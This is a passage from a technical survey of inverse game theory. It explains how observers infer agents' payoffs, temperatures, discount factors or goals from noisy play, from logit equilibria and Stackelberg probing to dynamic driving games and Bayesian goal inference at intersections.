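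If the observer assumed exact equilibrium instead, both right-hand sides would be zero. The kicker's indifference would require $\theta_1 = 1.56\,\theta_2$, and the keeper's would require $\theta_1 = 1.05\,\theta_2$. The only exact fit would be the useless solution $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works this out for zero-sum games in general, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. If the agents have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m + n - 2$ equations. With ten actions each, that gives 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the observer can't recover an arbitrary table. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the two actions, and look for the $d$ weights. With a known temperature, the weights are identifiable if and only if $d$ of the equations are independent. The observer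 estimates the frequencies, puts them into the equations and solves by least squares.

The observer doesn't have to solve the game for each candidate set of payoffs, since the observed frequencies already show how the agents play. The difficulty of computing equilibria leads Aguirre Salazar and colleagues to consider inference from quantal response equilibrium generally intractable. (Researchers have also combined quantal response with limited depth of reasoning, which adds another unknown.)

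The estimates can still be sensitive to sampling error. In the penalty game, suppose the observer records the kicker going left 50 per cent of the time instead of 48.9, a typical error after 2,000 kicks. The estimates fall from 3 and 2 to about 2.5 and 1.6. Payoffs for rare actions are also hard to estimate. If the observer of actions A, B and C watches 100 rounds, C will probably appear between zero and three times. Seeing C twice instead of once would change its estimated payoff by 0.69, and if C never appears, the logarithm is infinite.

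### Payoffs and temperature have no separate scale

The penalty calculation assumed a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the same frequencies give payoffs of about 30 and 20, and the predicted behaviour is identical. Every logit model has this ambiguity of scale, because only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects the choices. The observer still learns that a goal on the left is worth about one and a half times a goal on the right, because that ratio is the same at every temperature.

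Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, aim to estimate payoffs and temperature together. They start from the same equations as Liao and colleagues, written as $X\theta = \tau y$. Here $\theta$ contains the payoff weights, $X$ depends on the features and the agents' probabilities, and $y$ contains the logarithms of the probability ratios. To fix the scale, they assume that the observer knows the length of $\theta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under this assumption, the weights and the temperature are identifiable if and only if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, so that only one direction of $\theta$ fits, and the agents do not choose completely at random.

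The observer first solves the equations by least squares as if the temperature were 1, which gives an estimate of $\theta/\tau$. If $\theta$ is known to have length 1 and this estimate has length 0.5, the estimated temperature is 2, and the observer doubles the estimate to get $\theta$. Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in $\theta$ and $\tau$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds, provided that the agents play every action with some minimum probability. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, as it does for the feasible payoff set.

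In simulated games with ten actions each and five unknown weights, the errors shrank at almost exactly this rate. Virk and colleagues then compared their estimator with the standard method, which takes the temperature as given, using 10,000 rounds, a true temperature of 2 and a true length of 1. Their estimator had an average error of 0.12. The standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given a temperature of 4.

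This comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest that their method is needed when the temperature is unknown, because nearly all of the error is in the scale of the weights. Halving the assumed temperature halves all the estimated weights, which for a vector of length 1 is already an error of 0.5, and doubling it gives an error of 1. Their own estimator gets the scale right because they supplied the correct length. In effect, they replaced the assumption that the observer knows the temperature with the assumption that the observer knows how much the agents care overall, and it is hard to see how an observer would usually know that. Their own test of a wrong length confirms that the scale depends on this assumption, since the estimated temperature is off by the same factor as the assumed length, while the relative weights remain accurate.

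The relative weights are enough to predict play in the same game or to tell which features matter most. Predicting how a fine or a subsidy would change behaviour also requires the scale, since a fine of 1 is large if the payoffs are 3 and 2 but small if they are 30 and 20.

That also suggests a way to measure the scale. Suppose someone pays the agent that chooses among A, B and C a bonus of 1 each time it plays B, while the others keep playing as before. The logarithm of the ratio of B's frequency to A's should then rise by $1/\tau$. If the agent used to play B once for every ten times it played A, and now plays it once for every six, the temperature is about 2. This works only if the bonus doesn't change the agent's temperature.

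### Whether the data or the noise model supplies the answer

All of these calculations rely on the logit formula. Haile and colleagues proved that without such a restriction on the errors, noisy equilibrium can fit any play in a single game. The following example applies their proof to two actions. Suppose an agent chooses an action 90 per cent of the time, although its payoff is 1 lower than the alternative's. This would happen if the agent overestimated the action's payoff by 1.5 with probability 0.9 and underestimated it by 13.5 with probability 0.1. These errors average to zero, so the agent is not biased, but 90 per cent of the time the worse action looks better by 0.5 and the agent chooses it.

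Haile and colleagues point out that if any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, an observer who doesn't know the payoffs may learn nothing about them from behaviour in one game. This remains true if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. The logit model limits which behaviour is compatible with given payoffs because it imposes both requirements and also specifies the shape of the distribution.

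The frequencies of 90, 9 and 1 per cent therefore support very different conclusions, depending on what the observer is willing to assume:

| Assumption about how the agent chooses | What the frequencies show about A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, no errors | All three are equally good |
| Independent errors that average zero, with any distributions | Nothing |
| Better actions are always more likely | A is better than B, and B is better than C |
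| Logit errors, temperature unknown | A's lead over C is about twice its lead over B |
| Logit errors, temperature 1 | A leads B by 2.30 and C by 4.50 |

The assumption that better actions are more likely comes from a reply to an earlier draft of Haile and colleagues' paper. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accept that the theory can't be tested without restrictions on the errors, and propose restricting the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs, an action must become more likely when only its own expected payoff rises, and actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than those with lower ones. These conditions rule out the agent in the last example, who usually chose the worse of two actions. They let the observer rank the actions by expected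 payoff without assuming a particular formula for the probabilities, which seems sensible when there is only one game to observe.

An observer can infer more from several games. Haile and colleagues show that if the errors have the same distribution in two games that differ only in their payoffs, the agent's choices must shift in a predictable direction. When the actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other, the combined probability of the top action, the top two, the top three and so on cannot fall. These expected payoffs account for the other agents' new behaviour, which the observer sees directly.

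In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a related statistical test that doesn't assume any particular error distribution, and tried it on laboratory data. For two games, the test is based on the condition that each action's change in expected payoff from one game to the other, times its change in probability, must add up to zero or more across all actions.

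The evidence is mixed on whether errors stay the same across games. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single error distribution accounted for behaviour across treatments, and others in which it did badly, including some where the errors appeared to grow with the stakes. If so, paying players a bonus in order to measure the temperature could change it. Most of these tests also come from laboratories, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can check the theory against them. An observer who has to infer the payoffs can use the same restrictions to narrow them down, but is then less able to test the restrictions.

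### An observer who moves first

An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation that these restrictions require. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The observer therefore doesn't have to infer what the follower believes about the leader's move, just as when agent 2 openly committed to its number in the two-target game.

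Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs. In one of their examples, the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other, whatever the leader does. The payoff of the worse action would seem irrelevant if the follower were perfectly rational, because such a follower would never choose it. If the follower does choose it, the leader gets 100 from one of its own moves and −99 from the other, compared with 0.9 and 1.1 when the follower chooses the better action.

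Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader should pick the move worth 1.1. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's precision $\lambda$ was estimated at 7.6 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At that level, the follower would choose its slightly worse action 32 per cent of the time. The move worth 1.1 against a rational follower would then lose the leader about 31 per round on average, while the other move would earn about 32. A leader who knew which action the follower preferred, but not by how much, could therefore choose the wrong move and lose heavily.

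Wu and colleagues show that noisy responses make the follower's payoffs much easier to learn. If the leader has $m$ actions and could see the follower's exact probabilities, it would need to try only $m$ different strategies, however many actions the follower has. Each strategy reveals all the differences between the follower's expected payoffs at once. The leader can never learn more than these differences. Adding a constant to all the follower's payoffs for one of the leader's moves doesn't affect the follower's choice, because the follower can't change the leader's move.

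In practice the leader sees one response at a time. The number of rounds it needs is then of the order of

$$\frac{m \log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of the follower's actions and $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the follower chooses any of them. Earlier methods, which assume a perfectly rational follower, can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

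The leader plays each of its actions many times, records the responses and inverts the logit formula. This method assumes $\lambda$ is known, so the problem of scale returns. Noise also helps only in moderation. A very noisy follower's choices barely depend on its payoffs, while a very precise follower almost never picks its worse actions and so reveals little about them. When two payoffs differ by 1, a follower with a precision of 7.6 picks the worse one about once in 2,000 rounds, and one with a precision of 16 about once in nine million.

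For precise followers, Wu and colleagues suggest that the leader replace moves that always draw the same response with a random mixture of moves, which they hope will make the follower's choice less clear-cut. This helped in their simulations, but it helped less as the follower approached perfect rationality.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* gives a more systematic way to choose informative moves. After each round, the leader updates its maximum likelihood estimate of the follower's cost parameters. It then looks for the move with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on the unknown parameters. The leader calculates this from its current estimate because it doesn't know the true values.

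Suppose a buyer offers a price each day to a seller whose production cost is unknown, and the seller accepts with logit probability $p$. The Fisher information in one offer is $\lambda^2 p(1-p)$, which is highest when the seller is equally likely to accept or refuse. The buyer would need about 25 times as many offers for the same precision if the seller accepted 99 per cent of the time. The buyer therefore learns most from prices close to its current estimate of the seller's cost. With several unknown parameters, the leader also has to choose which uncertainty to reduce. It could, for instance, reduce the overall uncertainty or concentrate on the parameter combination it knows least about.

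The most informative offer is rarely the most profitable one, so learning usually means giving up some profit. Accurate knowledge doesn't always help either. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) study a leader who revises its belief about the follower partway through a game and then replans. They prove that a leader who starts with a false belief can end up with a lower total cost than one who knows the truth throughout. The early moves of the original plan made sense only in combination with later moves that the leader drops when it replans, so the correct belief doesn't guarantee the best early moves.

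A more basic problem is that the follower may realise what the leader is doing. The active method assumes that the follower responds to each move according to its true cost in that round, and Wu and colleagues make the same assumption about its payoffs. But a follower who expects the leader to use what it learns from these responses has a reason to respond differently.

Suppose the seller's cost is 4, and the buyer plans to probe for a while and then settle on a price 1 above its estimate of that cost. The final price is 5 if the seller responds honestly, but 8 if it responds throughout as if its cost were 7. If this pretence means refusing ten offers of 5 during the probing, the seller gives up a profit of 10, which it recovers within four sales because each one earns it 3 more. No statistical test of the responses can detect the pretence, since an honest seller with a cost of 7 would respond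 the same way, and more rounds of probing would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong estimate.

The buyer could try to allow for this by modelling the seller as caring about future prices as well as today's. A refusal would then be weaker evidence of a high cost, and the buyer would need to know how patient the seller is and how much the seller knows about the buyer's plans. The buyer could also learn from followers who have little to gain from hiding their payoffs. Wu and colleagues point out that an internet platform or a policymaker could apply their method to the responses of a whole population. One shopper among thousands has almost no influence on the estimate, so they have little reason to turn down a price that suits them.

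## Moving agents seen through noisy and incomplete tracks

A camera or laser scanner records roughly where each car was, but not how hard its driver braked, and it records nothing while a lorry blocks the view. The standard methods for inferring objectives from traffic encounters needed an exact record of every car's motion, steering and acceleration. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do level-1 inference without such a record. *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to encounters that are still in progress.

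They model an encounter as a dynamic game. The state $x_t$ lists the position, heading and speed of every car at step $t$. Each driver $i$ chooses controls $u^i_t$, which are steering and acceleration, and the laws of motion give the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^1_t, \dots, u^N_t).$$

A driver's cost at each step, $g^i_t$, is a weighted sum. In the two-car example it has five terms: distance from a goal near the end of the trajectory, closeness to the other car, speed, steering and acceleration. The observer knows the goals and tries to infer the weights. Peters and colleagues fix the scale by making the weights add up to 1, and they keep the weights on steering and acceleration above zero.

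The drivers play an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each driver fixes a whole sequence of controls at the start.

### What an optimal plan has to satisfy

Nobody can compare a plan with every alternative, but one can check whether a small change would help. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this check into equations. The complication is that braking now changes the car's position and speed at every later moment. The conditions deal with this by means of a price $p^i_t$, which is how fast driver $i$'s remaining cost would rise if something nudged the state at step $t$. The path must obey the laws of motion, and every driver's prices and controls must satisfy

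$$p^i_t = \nabla_x g^i_t + A_t^\top p^i_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{u^i} g^i_t + (B^i_t)^\top p^i_{t+1} = 0.$$

Here $A_t$ and $B^i_t$ describe how the next state responds to small changes in the current state and in driver $i$'s controls. In the first equation, the total cost of a small change in the state is its immediate cost plus the cost of its later effects. In the second, the added discomfort of braking slightly harder exactly equals the later cost it avoids.

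Suppose a driver brakes at 2 m/s² and the cost of braking is $\theta a^2$, where $a$ is the deceleration and $\theta$ is a weight. Braking slightly harder raises this cost at a rate of $2\theta a = 4\theta$. If braking harder would also cut later costs at a rate of 2, $\theta$ must be 0.5.

The conditions rule out only improvements that come from small changes to a path. A path can satisfy them even though a driver would do better with a very different plan, such as passing on the other side.

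### From least violation to best fit

Earlier methods, including those of Rothfuß and colleagues and of Awasthi and Lamperski, put the recorded states and controls directly into these equations, then choose the weights and Lagrange multipliers that minimize the sum of squared violations. The calculation is fast because the weights and multipliers enter the equations linearly and the observer can treat each driver separately.

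Few sensors record acceleration, and calculating it from positions magnifies errors. If each position is off by about 0.1 m and the sensor takes ten readings a second, the calculated acceleration is typically off by about 24 m/s², more than twice the rate at which an ordinary car can brake. An observer who trusts such figures has to attribute strange objectives to the driver to explain them.

Peters and colleagues instead treat the true path as unknown too. Their method looks for the weights, path, controls and prices that make the measurements $y$ most probable, while requiring the path to satisfy every driver's conditions exactly:

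$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u,\,p}\; P(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to the KKT conditions of every driver under } \theta.$$

The calculation goes as follows.

1. The observer finds the path that best fits the measurements and obeys the laws of motion, ignoring objectives. This is only a starting point.
2. The observer guesses the weights. The starting path will usually not be an equilibrium under them.
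3. A standard optimisation program adjusts the weights, path, controls and prices together until the path satisfies the conditions and lies as close to the measurements as possible.

The result includes estimates of whatever the sensor missed, such as speeds. The program searches for the weights and the equilibrium at the same time, so it doesn't have to solve the game again for each candidate set of weights. But the search is harder because the weights now multiply unknown states. There can be several solutions that no small adjustment improves, and a bad starting point can lead to the wrong one.

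The path only has to lie close to the measurements, so a wobble in the record can be treated as sensor error, without assuming the driver had a reason for it.

### Tests on simulated traffic

Peters and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid each other on the way to their goals. They made 40 noisy recordings of one 25-second encounter at each of 22 noise levels, 880 in all. In one version the observer measured the full state, and in another it measured everything except the speeds. They compared their method with the least-violation method, using the smoothing in step 1 to supply the states and controls that the least-violation method needs.

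Without noise, both methods recovered the true weights. As the noise increased, the older method quickly got worse, especially when speeds were missing. In 104 of the 880 cases with full measurements, and 218 of those without speeds, its weights were so poor that Peters and colleagues couldn't compute an equilibrium from them. This never happened with their method, which had a similar advantage in a simulated motorway scene with five cars.

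In the five-car results, hiding the speeds barely changed the older method's error in the weights but made its reconstructed paths much worse, so it is useful to measure both errors. Some weights affect the path far more than others, and a method that fits the path directly takes this into account.

In the 2023 extension, the observer sees only the start of the encounter and predicts the next ten steps. With five observed steps, Peters and colleagues' method predicted the cars' positions better than the older method did with fifteen. In one case, a car turned left early to avoid meeting the other car much later. The new method inferred a modest dislike of closeness from this turn. The older method has to treat the last observed moment as the end of the game, so it could explain the turn only with an extreme dislike of closeness, and it predicted that the cars would rush away from each other.

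In all these tests, the simulated drivers planned exactly as the method assumes, had costs of the assumed form and knew one another's weights. The experiments are good evidence that the method can handle noise and gaps, but they don't test whether real drivers behave this way or what happens when drivers are wrong about each other.

### Keeping up with an encounter in progress

As an encounter goes on, the record gets longer and the calculation larger, so Peters and colleagues use a moving window. In their five-car example, the observer keeps the last 5 seconds of measurements and looks 10 seconds ahead. One equilibrium path has to cover all 15 seconds. Its first 5 seconds have to fit the measurements, and the remaining 10 are the prediction. The window then moves forward, and the observer repeats the calculation with the newest measurements.

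This makes inference and prediction a single problem, in which the weights must fit the past and imply a sensible future. The method is slower than the older one, though Peters and colleagues call its running time moderate. They show an example run of the five-car version but give no error figures for it. The method produces a single best estimate at each moment, whereas *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) approximates a posterior.

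### Agents who react to the current state

Real drivers keep watching the road and adjust to what they see, unlike open-loop drivers, who carry out a fixed plan whatever happens. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent has a strategy that sets its controls for every possible state, and the strategies must remain an equilibrium from any state the game might reach. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same costs can produce very different paths in open-loop and feedback equilibria. An observer who assumes fixed plans may therefore infer the wrong costs.

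A small game from their paper illustrates the difference. We can picture it as two people pushing a cart towards a mark. At each step, the cart's distance $x$ from the mark changes by the sum of their pushes, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Agent 1's cost is $Q_1x^2 + u_1^2$ and agent 2's is $Q_2x^2 + 2u_2^2$, so pushing is harder for agent 2. The cart starts 10 m from the mark, and the agents have two steps and care equally about reaching it, with $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$.

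If they fix their pushes in advance, the cart moves to 3.23 m and then to 1.29 m. If they respond to where the cart is, it moves to 3.40 m and then to 1.36 m. They push less at first because each expects the other to make up part of any shortfall later. An observer who assumed fixed plans would conclude from the gentler first push that they care roughly 8 per cent less about the mark than they actually do.

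Even an observer who assumes the right kind of play can infer the wrong costs. Li and colleagues prove that $Q_1 = ½$ and $Q_2 = 2$ would move the cart along exactly the same path as equal concern, from any starting point, so more recordings of the cart don't help. The two sets of costs differ in how much each agent pushes. With equal concern, agent 1 contributes 4.49 m of the first move and agent 2 contributes 2.11 m, and with the other costs these figures are swapped. An observer who could measure the pushes would know immediately which costs were right.

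Li and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights to reduce the number of solutions. Here the penalty would correctly select (1, 1), but it would also select (1, 1) if the true weights were (½, 2).

Their own method guesses the costs and the initial state, computes an approximate feedback equilibrium, compares it with the measurements and adjusts the guesses. They tested it on a simulated lead car that steers a follower into a particular lane. The observer could not see speeds, and saw nothing between steps 11 and 19 of 40. At ten levels of noise, the method recovered the path more accurately than the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues, and the costs it inferred predicted behaviour better from new starting positions. The simulated drivers used feedback strategies, which put the open-loop method at a disadvantage.

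Peters and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that fixed plans are realistic when agents can't see what happens next or don't take future information into account. Agents who keep replanning also react to events, even if they make each plan as if they won't replan. Replanning this way would not reproduce the behavior in the cart example, though, where the agents push less because they anticipate each other's later reactions.

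### Agents who look only a short way ahead

The methods so far weight present and future costs equally. With these methods, a driver who brakes late for a junction appears not to mind braking hard, when he may not have thought about the junction yet. *Inferring Short-Sightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 and multiplies its cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The observer infers $\gamma$ along with the other parameters.

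Agents that are short-sighted in this sense still work out fully what the others will do, unlike agents with a low depth of reasoning, but they give less weight to later costs. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.6$, a cost one second ahead has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

In a simulation based on a real crossing in Austin, Texas, Armstrong and colleagues had two short-sighted pedestrians cross a junction diagonally. They generated 2,500 noisy recordings of the pedestrians' positions, without their speeds, and compared their method with one that fixes $\gamma$ at 1. Their method reconstructed the paths about 30 per cent more accurately. When the recordings included speeds, this advantage shrank as the noise increased.

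They measured error against the true path, so using their method's two extra parameters to fit noise in the recordings would have increased the error. The result shows how much accuracy an observer can lose by assuming foresight when agents have little of it. It does not measure how short-sighted actual pedestrians are.

The discount factors are harder to estimate. In an example where both were 0.6, Armstrong and colleagues found that the path hardly changed as long as the two factors were similar and both above about 0.5, so many pairs fit almost equally well. The researchers added a small penalty for factors below 1, equivalent to a prior belief that people look ahead, and noted that one could just as easily favour short-sightedness. A later version of the paper, *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024), also allows factors above 1, for agents who care more about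 later costs than immediate ones.

### How many recordings are enough

Error bounds are easier to prove for linear-quadratic Gaussian games, which have linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed disturbances. Under suitable conditions, each agent's feedback strategy then has the form $u = -Kx - \alpha$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the agent's control. In *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2025) estimate $K$ and $\alpha$ at every step by regressing controls on states across many recordings, then work backwards from the last step to find costs that would produce these strategies. The costs can change over time, for example if drivers worry more about collisions when they are close together.

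To estimate the strategy at one step to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the observer needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ recordings. Ren and Kamgarpour prove that the error in the costs at step $t$ of $T$ is then proportional to $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^{T-t+1}$. This bound is lower for earlier steps because each calculation relies on the results for the steps after it. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 20 steps, the bound for the first step is only 82 per cent.

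The error in this result is the distance from the costs that the method would find if it knew the strategies exactly, and those may differ from the agents' real costs. In one of Ren and Kamgarpour's examples, with three agents, each agent's costs at each step contain 13 unknown numbers, but the equilibrium gives only four equations. The method picks one of the many solutions, and more recordings bring the estimate closer to that one. The proof also assumes accurate measurements of the states, so it doesn't cover the tracks with missing speeds that Peters and colleagues used.

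In a simulated junction with three cars, the costs reproduced the cars' motion well when the observer had enough recordings. The average error in the states was 0.07 when the observer knew the strategies exactly, 0.10 with 100 recordings and 0.47 with 20. The corresponding errors in the controls were 0.02, 0.13 and 0.73.

In *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025), which deals with continuous time, even short recordings were enough to reproduce the agents' average path, but not how much they varied around it. Recordings five times as long reduced all the errors by factors of between 6 and 19. With even longer recordings, the errors in the variation levelled off, and further improvement would require more recordings.

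### Using the costs in a different system

Observers often want to use the estimated costs for something new, such as predicting how the same drivers would behave in different cars. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* bounds the extra cost to the agents if one computes their strategies for the new dynamics from the estimated costs instead of the true ones. The bound is proportional to the change $\epsilon$ in the dynamics and the error in the costs. It applies even if the estimated costs differ from the true ones, as long as both lead to the same behaviour in the original system.

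The constant in front of $\epsilon$, however, grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. With three agents and 20 steps it could easily have more than a hundred digits, so in practice experiments are needed to judge whether a particular transfer is safe. In a simulated junction, the extra cost rose roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$ up to 0.075 and then much faster. At 0.1, the cars no longer crossed the junction as they had originally.

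Ren and Kamgarpour also estimated the costs of three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor and used them to drive the robots on other surfaces. On the laboratory floor itself, the average extra cost was 0.77. The other surfaces added to this figure as follows:

| Surface | Change in dynamics | Increase in average extra cost | Increase per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.195 | 1.69 | 8.7 |
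| Fabric | 0.618 | 5.36 | 8.7 |
| Wet floor | 2.81 | 41.48 | 14.8 |

On paper and fabric, the increase in cost is almost exactly proportional to the change in dynamics. But the experiment compares real runs under the estimated costs with calculated runs under the true ones, so the figures also include ordinary driving errors. This is probably why the extra cost isn't zero on the laboratory floor. On the wet floor, the wheels slipped and the robots didn't move at all, and they probably wouldn't have moved under the true costs either.

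## An intersection: inferring a driver's goal before the driver turns

A driverless car approaches an intersection as another car comes the other way. The other car will either go straight or turn left across the driverless car's path. It drives down the same lane in both cases until it reaches the intersection, so the driverless car may have to decide whether to brake before it has seen any sign of a turn. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this problem and tested it in simulation. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues) added camera images.

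The driverless car is the observer. Each driver $i$ pays a cost at every step of

$$\|p^i - g^i\|^2 + 0.1\,\|u^i\|^2 + 400\,\max(0,\; d_{\min} - d)^3,$$

where $p^i$ is the car's position, $g^i$ its goal, $u^i$ its steering and acceleration, and $d$ the distance between the cars. The last term applies only when the cars are closer than $d_{\min}$. The observer knows all of this except the other driver's goal, which is a point on the map.

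### Why early motion settles so little

Maximum likelihood picks the goal whose path best fits the recorded positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record contains 15 positions, each with a typical error of 10 cm, and that the paths for "straight" and "left" differ by only 2 cm at each position. The wrong goal will then fit better about 35 per cent of the time. Once the paths differ by 20 cm at each position, this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 records.

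Jain and colleagues mapped the likelihood over all possible goals at two moments of a simulated encounter and found large areas where it was nearly flat. A search for the maximum in such an area can end almost anywhere. In this encounter it kept settling on a goal straight ahead of the oncoming car, which explained the car's motion so far. The oncoming car then turned left. By the time the estimate reflected the turn, the driverless car had committed to crossing and couldn't avoid a collision.

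A maximum likelihood estimate is the most probable point of the posterior under a uniform prior, in which every point in the search area is equally plausible beforehand, including points that no driver ever heads for. An observer who knew that half of all drivers turn left would do better. In the 2 cm example, this observer would usually put the probability of a left turn between 38 and 75 per cent, which fairly reflects the evidence in the record.

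### Learning the prior from unlabelled encounters

The observer is not given this prior, and computing the posterior exactly would require solving a game for every possible goal. An older approach, the particle filter, tracks many candidate goals and solves a game for each. The unscented Kalman filter, also older, needs fewer solutions but describes the posterior with a single peak, which could fall between the two goals, where no driver is heading.

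Liu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They add a game solver to the rebuilding stage. Training repeats these steps:

1. The first network, the encoder, takes 15 steps of both cars' positions and headings, and returns a normal distribution over 16 hidden numbers, $z$.
2. The program draws a $z$ from this distribution, and the second network, the decoder, turns it into a goal.
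3. The game solver computes the paths that both cars would take in equilibrium if the other driver had that goal.
4. The program compares these paths with the record and adjusts both networks.

The adjustments aim to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid y)$ is the encoder's distribution for record $y$ and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards paths that match the record. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the standard normal.

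To adjust the networks, the program has to compute how the equilibrium paths would change if the goal moved slightly. The KKT conditions from the previous section must still hold after the goal moves, which gives a set of linear equations for the change in the paths.

The training data don't label where the drivers wanted to go. The networks can still learn to infer goals because the solver uses the decoder's output as a goal in the game, and the output can improve the match only in this way. Many records come from late in an encounter, when the car has visibly turned or gone straight, and the networks can learn from these which goals are common.

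After training, the observer can sample from the learned prior by drawing $z$ from the standard normal and decoding it. To sample from the posterior, it instead draws $z$ from the encoder's distribution for the current record. If the record contains no information about the goal, moving the encoder's distribution away from the standard normal doesn't improve the training objective, so the posterior stays close to the prior. The posterior can have two peaks even though the distribution of $z$ has only one, because the decoder may map some values of $z$ to left-turn goals and the rest to straight-on goals.

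Training took about 14 hours, but drawing 1,000 samples takes only about 7 milliseconds because it doesn't involve solving any games.

### Planning for more than one goal

The driverless car can plan for only the other driver's most probable goal or for the whole posterior over goals. Suppose yielding carries a penalty of 5 whatever the other driver does, while going first carries no penalty if the other car goes straight and a penalty of 100 if it turns left. If the probability of a left turn is 40 per cent, a car that plans only for the most probable goal will go first, because the other car will probably go straight. If the car plans for the whole posterior, the expected penalty for going first is 40, so it yields. It will keep yielding until the probability of a left turn falls below 5 per cent.

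The experiments used a solver from *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) for the second kind of planning. The car minimises its expected cost across several versions of the other driver, one for each possible goal. It can prepare a separate plan for each version, but all the plans must begin with the same moves, up to the time when the car expects to know the other driver's goal. If that time is very late, the car needs one set of moves that is acceptable in every case, and may slow down more than necessary. For the intersection, Liu and colleagues simplified the posterior by grouping the 1,000 samples into two clusters.

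### Collision rates in 1,500 simulated encounters

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on 560 simulated encounters, which they cut into 34,600 overlapping records of 15 steps. The other driver's goal was equally likely to be turning left or going straight on, with some variation around each. They then ran 1,500 test encounters with different starting positions for the driverless car. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in encounters where the driverless car knew the other driver's goal, so some "collisions" may have been near misses.

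| What the driverless car plans for | Collisions when the left-turning car arrives first | Collisions when the driverless car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable point of the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood estimate, search started at random | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood estimate, search started from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
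| One goal drawn from the prior, with no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The first column of results is the harder test, because the driverless car has to recognise the left turn in time to yield. The percentages correspond to 0, 1, 22, 21 and 23 collisions in 129 encounters. Planning for the whole posterior therefore led to only one fewer collision than planning for its most probable point. That difference could be chance, since a planner that collided 2 per cent of the time would still have a 7 per cent chance of completing 129 encounters without a collision. The gap between the two posterior planners and the other three is far too large to be chance.

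The last row comes from a planner that picks one goal at random from the prior, which gives left and straight equal chances, and never revises it. The maximum likelihood planner could observe everything the other car did, but had only one fewer collision. In this test, a planner that used weak data without a prior was about as unsafe as one that ignored the data.

The data could still be useful. The planner in the second row also commits to a single goal, but it infers that goal by combining the same data with the prior, and it had one collision instead of 22. This is probably because the first signs of a turn are ambiguous only to an observer who considers every goal possible. To that observer, a slight drift to the left fits a goal slightly to the left of straight ahead. If the observer knows that drivers go either straight on or fully left, the same drift is good evidence of a left turn.

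Starting the maximum likelihood search from the prior hardly helped, because the prior set only the starting point and nothing then kept the search near plausible goals.

When the driverless car arrived first, the percentages correspond to 5 collisions in 580 encounters when it planned for the whole posterior and 13 when it planned for the most probable point. Planning for a single goal sometimes made both cars accelerate into the intersection and then brake together. When the other car went straight, planning for a single goal was the most efficient, while planning for the whole posterior was needlessly cautious in a few encounters.

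### Adding a camera image

A car that has just come into view has no recorded motion, but its indicator may be flashing. Jain and colleagues therefore gave the encoder an image of the other car as well as its track, and trained the decoder to reproduce features of the image too. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. In the test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, and the networks had to learn this rule from 700 unlabelled encounters.

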